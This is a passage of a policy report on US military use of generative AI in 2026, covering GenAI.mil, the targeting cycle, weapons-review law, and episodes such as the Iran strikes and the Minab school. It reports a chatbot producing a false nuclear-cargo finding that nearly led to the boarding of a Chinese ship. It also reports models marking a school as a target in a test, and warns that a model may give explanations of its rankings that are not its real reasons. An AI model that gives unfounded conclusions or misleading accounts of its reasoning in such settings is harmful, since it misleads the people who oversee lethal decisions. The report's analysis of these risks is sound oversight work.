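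At the conference where Mazol spoke, Stanley said the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", meaning computing power. He wanted the department to match the size of the model to the job. A large model that reformats a memo uses computing power that another office may need.

### What they use it for

Most recorded uses are office work. Early users wrote memos and made slides. Pentagon officials have also described using the service to draft reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Congress requires these reports so it can oversee the department, and an invented figure in one could mislead it. In June 2026 the CDAO began moving the contents of GAMECHANGER, its search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. Looking up which rule applies is probably one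 of the safer uses, because the user can open the rule and read it.

An OpenAI official told Nextgov that logistics staff could also reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transport requests, and that Northern Command, which defends the US homeland, could plan disaster relief with civilian agencies. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work who said that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, routine and full of documents. This is a plausible sales case, but it describes what staff could do rather than what they are doing.

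The most striking claim about what staff have done concerns the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In testimony to Congress in May 2026, the department said that the corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in US Southern Command's area, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean. An operations order tells each unit what to do, where and when. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, where the department said a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. Even taking the shorter of those periods, that is about four times as fast with far fewer people. (Whether such an order counts as "non-combat" work is a separate question.)

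The comparison is with traditional practice, not a particular earlier order, and the testimony, as Military Times reported it, did not cover quality. The faster order is a gain only if the units that received it didn't spend the saved weeks correcting it. It is also unclear whether the corps had expert help. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil Task Force has placed technical experts in operational units, according to ExecutiveGov's *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (2026). If those experts worked on the order, a staff with only a login should expect to save less time.

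At the November conference, Hetrick also said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. His team made a Spot Report Agent for the White House's World Cup task force, which included people from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military. He said it cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, leaving officials more time to respond to events. Ninety seconds leaves little time for a person to read the report, and if the figure excludes that reading, the saving is smaller than it sounds.

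It isn't clear whether either agent ran on GenAI.mil. Hetrick's team builds on several platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which supports targeting, and MeriTalk does not say which platform each agent used. It is also unclear whether GenAI.mil hosted Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot the Army developed for its recruiters in under three months. Recruiters can ask it which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it, and it answers from selected, approved Army guidance. Mark Rodriguez, an Army IT specialist, said it reduced the demands on senior recruiters, but the report gives no figure for the time saved.

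Officials who built, ran or promoted the tools reported all of these gains, and neither Military Times nor MeriTalk mentions a measurement by anyone else. The CDAO says more broadly that staff have cut many tasks "from months to days," but doesn't name any of them. The claims may still be true, since people who save weeks of drafting usually notice. But units that volunteer for a new tool and get expert help are the likeliest to succeed, and officers rarely go to conferences to describe unsuccessful agents. A better test would have two similar staffs plan the same exercise, one with the chatbot and one without, and have officers grade the orders without knowing which staff used it.

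### "Not for combat"

When ChatGPT Mil launched, OpenAI and Pentagon officials told reporters on background that they didn't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI also said combat use would be impractical because ChatGPT needs a network connection and a lot of computing power, and a unit under fire may have neither. The department is testing other tools for combat.

That statement of intent by unnamed officials is weaker than a rule. The Pentagon has insisted on its right to use the AI it buys as it sees fit, which is the main issue in its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI's February announcement described safeguards that support "all lawful uses", which include much of combat. OpenAI's practical reason also rules out less than it appears to, because many of the people who plan attacks work in headquarters with good network connections.

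Mazol said in September that the Pentagon would also put the same models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which are closed to most people who hold a clearance. Stanley had said in the summer that the department was considering moving GenAI.mil itself to higher classification levels. If that happens, the officials will have to either extend their assurance to a service that also holds war plans or limit that assurance to the unclassified version.

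## Where does administrative work end and combat support begin?

An Army corps had already used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise when officials said they didn't want staff to use the service's chatbots for combat. Whether the order crossed the line depends on what counts as combat. If the word covers only the firing of weapons, no use of a chatbot counts, even picking the target. If it covers everything that helps an army fight, it includes payroll and kitchens, and staff could hardly use a chatbot at all. Most people draw the line somewhere in between, in the work that leads up to an attack.

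### Reading and writing in the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the process of finding a possible target, choosing and striking it, and assessing the result. US forces commonly teach it as six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For attacks planned days ahead, staff follow a longer version that starts with the commander's aims.

To find a particular man, analysts go through intercepted radio messages, patrol reports and interviews with prisoners. Much of this is in another language, and there is more of it than they can read. A chatbot can translate the material, summarise it and list every mention of his name or call sign.

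Fixing a target means establishing who it is and where. If one message places a commander at a school on Tuesday and a patrol report places him at a farm, an analyst has to work out whether one report is wrong or he moved. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a passage from the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 in which AI is expected to help with this by comparing data "from multiple platforms" to check that the information is true.

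Tracking keeps the location up to date until someone can act on it. A model can add each new sighting to a log and flag any that contradicts the last one.

In the target step, officers decide whether to attack and how. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, and check the rules and the lists of protected places. Staff collect the evidence in a file for the person who approves the attack. A model can draft that file, find the relevant rules, or rank the target against others.

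Engaging is the attack itself, although it also begins with a written order that tells a unit what to hit and when. To assess the result, analysts read the pilots' reports and any new intercepts. If they conclude that the commander probably survived, the headquarters starts looking for him again.

All six steps involve documents, and only one needs a weapon. Although preparing the file can look like clerical work, the file has a large effect on the decision because the officer who approves the attack may never read the original intercepts. If the summary leaves out a message in which the commander mentions families living in the building, the officer decides without knowing about them. A model that summarizes intercepts can therefore affect whether an attack goes ahead, even if it never recommends anything.

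### Four tests and five requests

There are at least four ways to decide whether a chatbot use is "non-combat". The tests below, and the requests used to compare them, are illustrations devised for this report, not official categories.

- Network test: the work is non-combat if the model runs on an unclassified network.
- Task test: the work is non-combat if it is of a permitted kind, such as administration, health care, training or supply, and combat if it is of a barred kind, such as planning operations or choosing targets.
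- Force test: the work is non-combat unless the output feeds a decision to use force.
- Check test: the work is non-combat if a person checks the output closely enough that any decision is really that person's own.

A military chatbot might receive these five requests. A mechanic asks for a summary of a maintenance rule. A logistics officer whose brigade is about to deploy to a war asks the model to reconcile the brigade's fuel and spares by matching unit reports against orders and deliveries. A staff officer on the unclassified network asks for a draft operations order for an exercise, as in the Army corps's case. On a secret network, an analyst asks for a summary of intercepts about a named enemy commander, and a targeting officer asks for a list of possible targets ranked by importance.

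| Request | Network test | Task test | Force test | Check test: non-combat only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a maintenance rule | Non-combat | Non-combat | Non-combat | the mechanic reads the rule |
| Reconcile a brigade's fuel and spares | Non-combat | Non-combat | Depends on who uses the totals | staff compare the totals with the records |
| Draft an operations order for an exercise | Non-combat | Combat | Non-combat, unless someone reuses it | staff go through every instruction |
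| Summarise intercepts about a commander | Combat | Depends on how the list treats intelligence | Depends on what the summary is for | the analyst reads the intercepts |
| Rank possible targets | Combat | Combat | Combat | officers assess every target themselves, including those the model ranked low |

The maintenance rule passes all four tests as long as the mechanic reads it. The tests give conflicting or unclear results for everything else, including the ranking of targets, which the check test would allow if officers redid all the work.

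The fuel and spares table is hard to classify because the logistics officer uses it to order parts, but the commander may also use it to decide whether the brigade can advance next week. The person typing the request may not know about the second use, and under a strict force test nearly all military supply work would count as combat. A narrower test would cover an output only if an error in it could put the wrong person or building under attack. A wrong fuel total could delay an advance or strand a unit, which is serious, but it would not cause an attack on the wrong target. Under this test, most supply work remains administrative, while the intercept summary counts as combat whenever someone uses it to plan an attack.

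The operations order shows how a draft's classification can change after it is written. The force test allows the draft because nobody uses force in an exercise. But staff write exercise orders to resemble real ones, so an order for a plausible operation in a real region could be issued for that operation with little more than new dates and units. The task test avoids this problem because it treats planning as combat work whether or not the plan is real, but it would also bar much harmless training.

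Whether a chatbot may summarise the intercepts depends on how the list of tasks is written. A test based on verbs would fail, since "summarise" describes both the mechanic's request and the analyst's. A list based on staff functions works better, but someone has to decide whether intelligence counts as combat support. Under terms like Anthropic's 2024 exception for foreign intelligence analysis, the analyst's request would probably be acceptable, even if the summary showed where the commander sleeps. A diplomat preparing for ceasefire talks might ask for the same summary, and the request alone would not show which purpose it served.

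The check test is close to the Pentagon's own position that responsibility lies with people. It is also the easiest test to pass on paper. An officer who receives 50 ranked targets and examines the top ten has checked those ten but not the ranking, because a more important target may be at number 40 or missing from the list.

The Pentagon has a demanding version of this test for code written by the same models. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety, and teams must record the models and versions they used. The instruction does not cover intelligence summaries or target lists. Code is also easier to check, since engineers can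 run it many times before anyone depends on it. The same approach would still be useful for a target file, because the officer approving an attack would at least know which passages a model had written.

The force test comes closest to what people usually mean by "non-combat", but applying it requires knowing how the chatbot's answer was later used. The network test is the simplest to apply because identifying the network requires no interpretation. However, summarising a maintenance rule on a secret network would fail it. A workable policy would probably use the force test to define the limit, and lists of tasks and networks to help staff follow it.

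### Sensitive answers from harmless data

Reconciling fuel and spares also raises the problem in Garrett Lee's logistics example, where the answer is more sensitive than the records behind it. Suppose the maintenance schedule shows that 30 of a brigade's 90 tanks need new transmissions in March, the supply records put delivery in May, and the deployment plan sends the brigade abroad in April. Someone with all three files can work out that the brigade will arrive with a third of its tanks unreliable or out of action, though no single file contains that fact.

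The connection between the files is sensitive, so protecting each file at its own level doesn't protect an answer that combines them. US classification rules have long let officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new. In practice, the work involved also gave some protection, because a person needed access to several systems and perhaps a few days to compare them. A chatbot with file upload can do the comparison in a minute for anyone allowed to open the files, including someone who only wants to order the transmissions earlier.

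Rules about what staff may type into a chatbot can't solve this problem, and neither can software that looks for secrecy markings, because a newly generated answer has no markings. MeriTalk reported that Lee advises considering how sensitive the conclusions could be, as well as the data. Brandon Dixon, co-founder of the security company Ent, argued at the same event that besides labelling sensitive data and approving applications, an organisation needs to know how people and agents use information in their work. The hard part is getting a person or software to recognise that a list of late spare parts is militarily important.

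A logistics officer might ask a chatbot to predict, from fuel deliveries, repair logs and rail timetables, which units in her brigade will be short of vehicles next month. If analysts obtain the same records for an enemy brigade and ask nearly the same question, the answer is a list of good places to attack, and the task has moved from supply to targeting.

### What the law and Pentagon policy cover

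Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it has no treaty obligation under Article 36, though Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. The main European allies of the United States are parties to the protocol and must follow the article.

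A chatbot that drafts memos is not a weapon in any ordinary sense, and states do not review office software under Article 36. But the article also covers any new "means or method of warfare", which is a broader category. A state that starts to choose its targets from lists ranked by a model has arguably adopted a new method, even if it bought the model as office software. On that reading, the state would have to review the practice of ranking targets, not the chatbot. On the opposing reading, the method is still the air strike, and the software only helps people plan it.

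Timing is another problem. States review a weapon when they develop or buy it, and at that point they know roughly what it will do, which they don't for a general-purpose model. Lawyers could reasonably treat the model as office software in January, and nothing in the article's wording clearly requires them to review it again when an analyst starts using it for target files in June. Each state also conducts its own reviews and does not have to publish them.

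A memorandum on drone defences that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows why it matters whether a system is classed as a weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. A sensor that shows a gun crew where to aim therefore gets a lighter review. The memorandum covers only counter-drone equipment, but if the Pentagon applied the same reasoning to software that shows officers where to look, that software would also get a lighter review.

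The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". DefenseScoop (2023) quotes the definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

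Most new weapons of this kind need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets can require both approvals again. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are some defensive systems supervised by an operator, such as those that intercept incoming missiles.

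The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". It very probably doesn't cover a chatbot that ranks targets for an officer, because the chatbot doesn't engage anything. The same is true of most decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or recommends a military decision that a person then makes. If engineers built the same ranking function into a missile battery, the directive would probably apply, because it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems.

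The directive makes the CDAO responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons, and it requires the armed services to design such systems to withstand deception and attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore overstates the gap when it reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific testing protocols for it. But the directive has no rule for AI that contributes to an attack from outside the weapon. It also binds only the Pentagon and, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

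The directive reproduces the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles, which apply to more than weapons. Under these principles, the department's AI is to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses. A general-purpose chatbot has no such use, because staff can ask it for almost anything. The Pentagon could still apply the principle to one repeated task at a time, such as summarising intercepts in a particular language, and test the model on that task.

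There is also confusion about what the directive requires of people. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". While the Pentagon was preparing the 2023 version, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The paper explained that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The defence official may have described current practice correctly, but the 2023 version still gives the Pentagon a way to approve weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

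### The revision that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update is to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". The memorandum does not specify whether the directive should cover decision-support software.

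No published update had been found by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without making it public. The 2023 version is the latest available to the public.

Before the deadline, people disagreed about how much the update would matter. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking for details of what the department was considering. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, and that the current text was meant to adapt to new technology. He thought Congress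 could do more good by putting into law the human role in decisions to use force.

Another policy document, the Joint Staff's targeting doctrine, is closer to what chatbots do, and it did change. It sets out how US forces decide what to attack, and officials approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine isn't secret, but the latest publicly released version dates from 2018. The passages Bloomberg saw describe current practice as "human in the loop", where a person initiates each action. They then look ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggest that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

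The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and says automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". It also says decisions made with AI raise "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply any. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a comprehensive process over several years. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

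Congress may go further than either document. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy bill with a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. NOTUS reported that the draft would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Planning is mostly text work, so that wording could apply to a headquarters chatbot that is not connected to any weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the systems the section covers would also have to record target selection data and logic, and let people intervene or stop them.

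The committee did not settle how much judgment is appropriate. The Arms Control Association saw the requirements for supervision and records as an attempt to explain the phrase, while NOTUS found that the text did not describe what the judgment would look like. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

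### The case that the line holds

The best argument for the present arrangement is that the networks are separate. Choosing a target takes recent information about where the enemy is, and nearly all of that is secret, so staff are not allowed to put it on GenAI.mil. Someone could ask Gemini there to rank targets, but without current locations the answer would be close to useless. On this view, separating the networks protects data and also keeps the unclassified chatbots away from the information needed for an attack. This safeguard doesn't depend on a supplier's promises or on each user's opinion of what counts as combat.

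On the secret networks, the argument is that people remain responsible. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The April doctrine likewise makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever automated tool they use. Commanders have always depended on summaries that somebody else wrote. A tired lieutenant can also leave out the message about families in the building, and nobody proposes weapons reviews for summaries written by people.

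Existing law also applies to the attack however the staff prepared for it, even if they used faulty software. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and to take precautions. If every text tool used near a headquarters needed a weapons review, lawyers would have to review search engines and would have less time to review missiles.

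Keeping AI out of targeting could also do harm. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that they hoped more AI would fix problems in the process. One possibility was to automatically check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Such a check could save civilians, but a strict "non-combat" rule would forbid it because it is combat support by nearly any test.

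### The case that it does not

The network argument holds for GenAI.mil as it stands, but only for that service. Under the May agreements, some of the same companies also supply models for the secret networks. Separating the networks then keeps secret data away from unclassified chatbots, while the combat work goes to a similar model on another network. Even now, GenAI.mil can help write an operations order, because a plan needs less secret information than a strike.

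Making a person responsible determines who answers for a mistake, but it doesn't ensure that anyone could have caught it. A person can check a summary only by going back to the sources, which takes much of the time the summary saved. According to the doctrine, AI will also shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and raise the tempo of operations. Some of the time saved will come from searching and typing, without reducing human judgment. If commanders want still more speed, checking will be the easiest step left to shorten.

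The comparison with the lieutenant also has limits. An officer usually knows whether a lieutenant is reliable and can ask him why he left something out. A model can answer the same question fluently without giving the true reason for the omission. The same model may also write summaries for hundreds of headquarters, so one weakness can affect all of them.

Some analysts think the legal category is out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the June memorandum, proposes treating the software kill chain, the connected steps from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. It recommends that regulation reflect the new definition and that the armed forces build such software into their doctrine, tactics and training, but it does not propose a ban. If the Pentagon adopted that idea, a model that ranks targets could face the kind of review that now applies to autonomous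 weapons. A model that summarises intercepts for the ranking might face it too, and officials would have to decide how far back the chain goes.

AI agents make it harder to tell where administrative work ends. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's head, said the Pentagon was building "an interoperable network of AI agents" to give commanders faster information while keeping human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. In such a network, one agent could summarise intercepted messages, a second could add the summary to the target file, and a third could rank the file against others. The first two jobs are clerical on their own. But if nobody reads the results between steps, a person first checks the work at the ranked list, after the software has already selected which messages to include. An officer who gets two minutes and a one-page summary at that point is still responsible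 for the attack, but can't check much.

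## What part have chatbots played in real operations?

News organisations have linked general-purpose models to three episodes in 2026 in which the US military used force or came close to it: the raid on Caracas in January, the air war against Iran that began on 28 February, and a plan to board a Chinese ship that spring. Nearly everything the public knows about the models' role comes from reporters' anonymous sources. These sources usually knew which product the military had used, but rarely described what someone typed, what the model answered, or who acted on it. Without those details, the public cannot tell whether a model summarised information or recommended an action.

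### The raid on Caracas

In January 2026 US special operations forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, and brought them to the United States to face drug charges. US forces also bombed sites across the capital, and Venezuela's defence ministry put the dead at 83, according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and the Pentagon, the White House, Anthropic and Palantir did not immediately answer its questions.

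According to Torre News' *Pentagon used Claude AI to kidnap Maduro* (2026), a second-hand account, Axios and the Journal both reported that the military used Claude during the operation to capture Maduro, not only to prepare for it. Claude's precise role remained unclear. The published accounts are consistent with uses ranging from translating radio traffic or condensing reports for officials in Washington to suggesting which building to search next or which air-defence site to bomb.

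Anthropic's spokesperson told Fox News that the company could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude, or any other model, in a specific operation. Accounts differ on what the company did in private. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how Claude was used. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites Axios as reporting that the company raised concerns about Claude's use in planning and carrying out the raid. Whether Anthropic had asked a question or made a complaint mattered in the dispute that followed, which ended with the Pentagon excluding the company. Both accounts suggest that Anthropic had no record of its own showing how Claude was used.

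Claude probably played some part, since two news organisations reported it and Anthropic was concerned enough to contact Palantir. Whether that part was closer to clerical work or to planning is still unknown.

### Language models inside Maven

The evidence from Iran is fuller, but it mostly concerns Maven Smart System, which is not a chatbot. The system includes language models, image-recognition software that dates from the original Project Maven, and databases of known sites. When an official says that Maven found a target, any of these components may have identified it.

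The most detailed account is The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which draws on anonymous interviews with more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel. As US officers planned the campaign, Maven suggested targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. The US version of Maven ran partly on Claude. Two people who knew the system said that combining Maven and Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time work and reduced Iran's ability to strike back. The tools also helped to evaluate each strike afterwards. If this is right, AI played a part in most steps of the targeting cycle.

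Officials have confirmed some uses of AI in operations. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, said on 11 March that AI tools were cutting processes from hours or days to seconds. He did not name any product, and he added that humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

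None of this separates Claude's work from the rest of Maven's. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, comes closest, describing the military as using Claude to speed up target analysis, produce other kinds of intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios. But "speed up target analysis" could cover very different arrangements. An officer who asks Maven for the ten most important missile sites within range of a carrier would see a ranked list in at least two cases. Claude might only turn the request into a database search, while a fixed formula written by staff ranks the sites, or it might read the intelligence reports on each site and rank the sites itself.

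A ranking produced by a formula is easier to check than one produced by a language model, because engineers can inspect the formula and run it again on corrected data, while a language model's explanation for its ranking may not be the real one.

It is fairly well established that the military was using Claude as the war began. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that the attack started within hours of the president declaring that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools. Anthropic's lawyers made the same point about the strikes in their lawsuit against the government, but they cited press reports. Fortune (2026) reported that in March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department.

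### A thousand targets in a day

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one every 90 seconds. CENTCOM counted 5,500 targets hit by 11 March, roughly 500 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary citing Reuters, puts the US total at 13,500 strikes and credits Maven with supporting almost all of them.

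These rates don't show how long anyone spent on each target. American planners had been preparing for a possible war with Iran for decades, and the Israeli military said the United States and Israel had spent thousands of hours identifying sites. Legal advisers review each target, and a three-star commander usually approves it. Much of that work could have been finished before the attack began. But planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, and three people familiar with the vetting told the Post that some older targets may not have been rechecked. "Supported" could also mean either that Maven proposed the target or only that the target appeared on Maven's map.

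Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that staff have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, which makes human control harder to ensure. He also thought leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory. By July, according to Axios, Cooper was telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list. The war was still under way in late November.

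Israel's use of the same software is much less well documented. Five people told the Post that the Israeli military also runs operations on Palantir's Maven, and an Israeli official counted more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March. The Post identified Claude only in the US version. It could not establish how far the two countries used the system for joint operations, or whether they relied mainly on the American version. Two people familiar with the planning, one from each country, said many of the locations on the target lists came from Israeli intelligence, but this does not show what a language model did with that data.

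### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths. Israel denied any role, and on 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

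The school building was on an American target list. One person told the Post that analysts had identified it as a factory and that officers had approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and a play area had been visible on Google Earth since 2017. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process said the volume of data could have overwhelmed the staff who updated it.

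Investigators also found that staff had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and that military systems did not exchange data, according to later reporting in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. In September, Bloomberg attributed the strike partly to "flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI". It also reported that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on Maven when selecting targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

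Others have blamed people. Albergotti (2026) does so in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, and said they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, a duty the attacker has whatever software it uses.

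These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. If analysts left an old entry in the database and officers then trusted a ranked list that Maven had built from it, people made the mistakes and also relied too much on AI. But none of these accounts shows that Claude, or any other language model, handled the school's entry. Stale data in an ordinary database would be enough to explain the strike. So would a language model leaving out the analyst's note when it summarised the file, but no reported evidence supports that guess.

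In November the evaluation company Vals published an experiment using satellite photographs of the site, but its results are not evidence about the strike. The researchers gave AI models photographs from 2024 and 2025, which showed the wall between the school and the base, and asked them to mark military targets with coordinates or boxes. In some trials the models could mark only three targets. The researchers counted an error when a model's box covered the school or its point fell inside the building's outline. Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking the school in 69 per cent of trials when told the images were real and in 72 per cent when told they came from a video game.

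The result is a strong reason not to let Opus 5.5 pick targets from photographs. It is not evidence of what happened on 28 February, because Anthropic launched the model in September, nearly seven months after the strike, and the simplified test did not reproduce Maven's data or officers' checks. Anthropic's spokesperson called the results unacceptable and said that today's models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, even for authorised customers.

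The official findings might settle what part AI played, but the Pentagon has not released them. AP (2026) reported in July that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting, and O'Connor noted that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

### The Chinese ship

The clearest account of a chatbot's role comes from an operation that US forces called off. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in September, in the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that a chatbot had helped to produce the report.

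The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

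Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed troops were preparing to board it, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source said the episode "almost started a war". The account rests on anonymous sources, several of whom agree on the main events. Neither the Pentagon nor the command concerned answered CNN's questions.

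CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the analyst had used a commercial or a government chatbot. That distinction may matter less than it seems. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of the commercial ones "wearing lipstick", according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

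The analyst asked the chatbot what a cargo was, an ordinary question for an intelligence office, and the answer went into an ordinary report. Nobody asked it to choose a target or recommend an attack, and the work would have counted as intelligence analysis on a list of permitted tasks. The mistake became dangerous because people further along the chain treated the conclusion as a fact to act on. The second use of AI probably made this more likely, since a report in the standard format looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the evidence.

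Human review stopped the operation, but only after aircraft were already flying. CNN's sources did not explain what prompted the review, so it is unclear whether a routine check caught the error, though late, or an officer happened to be curious and caught it by luck.

### Emil Michael's account

In November 2026 Emil Michael told a Wall Street Journal conference that the military was still quite conservative in its use of AI for fighting. He said that developing targets relied less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other investigation led by people. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said of AI-generated targets, according to the Journal's report, carried by Hindustan Times. He insisted on appropriate human judgment at every level and declined to comment on the strike on the school. The Journal reported that planning for that strike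 had involved an AI targeting system, but did not explain what the system did.

Michael is a senior official who spoke on the record, unlike most of the Post's sources. Part of his job is to promote military AI, so he has little obvious reason to play it down. His account also fits several facts. The target lists for Iran drew on decades of planning, analysts kept the database by hand, and the reported errors behind the school strike are mostly those of an old-fashioned, understaffed process.

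Michael's account is harder to reconcile with what other officials said in the spring. A military that relied on Maven to identify its most important targets, and cut days of work to seconds, was using AI for more than a small part of the job. Both accounts could still be true if Michael meant the slow work of establishing what a building is, while Cooper and Klare's officials meant searching, ranking and matching targets to weapons. In that case, people supply most of the facts, and software strongly influences which facts a commander sees first.

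Timing may also explain some of the difference. Michael was describing current practice in November, months after the opening strikes and after the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. He also had reason to be cautious, because the inquiry into the school strike was unpublished and any strong claim about AI's role in targeting would have invited questions about the strike. His statement is good evidence of the Pentagon's position, but it doesn't establish what the software did on 28 February, and he did not claim that it did.

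### What outsiders would need to see

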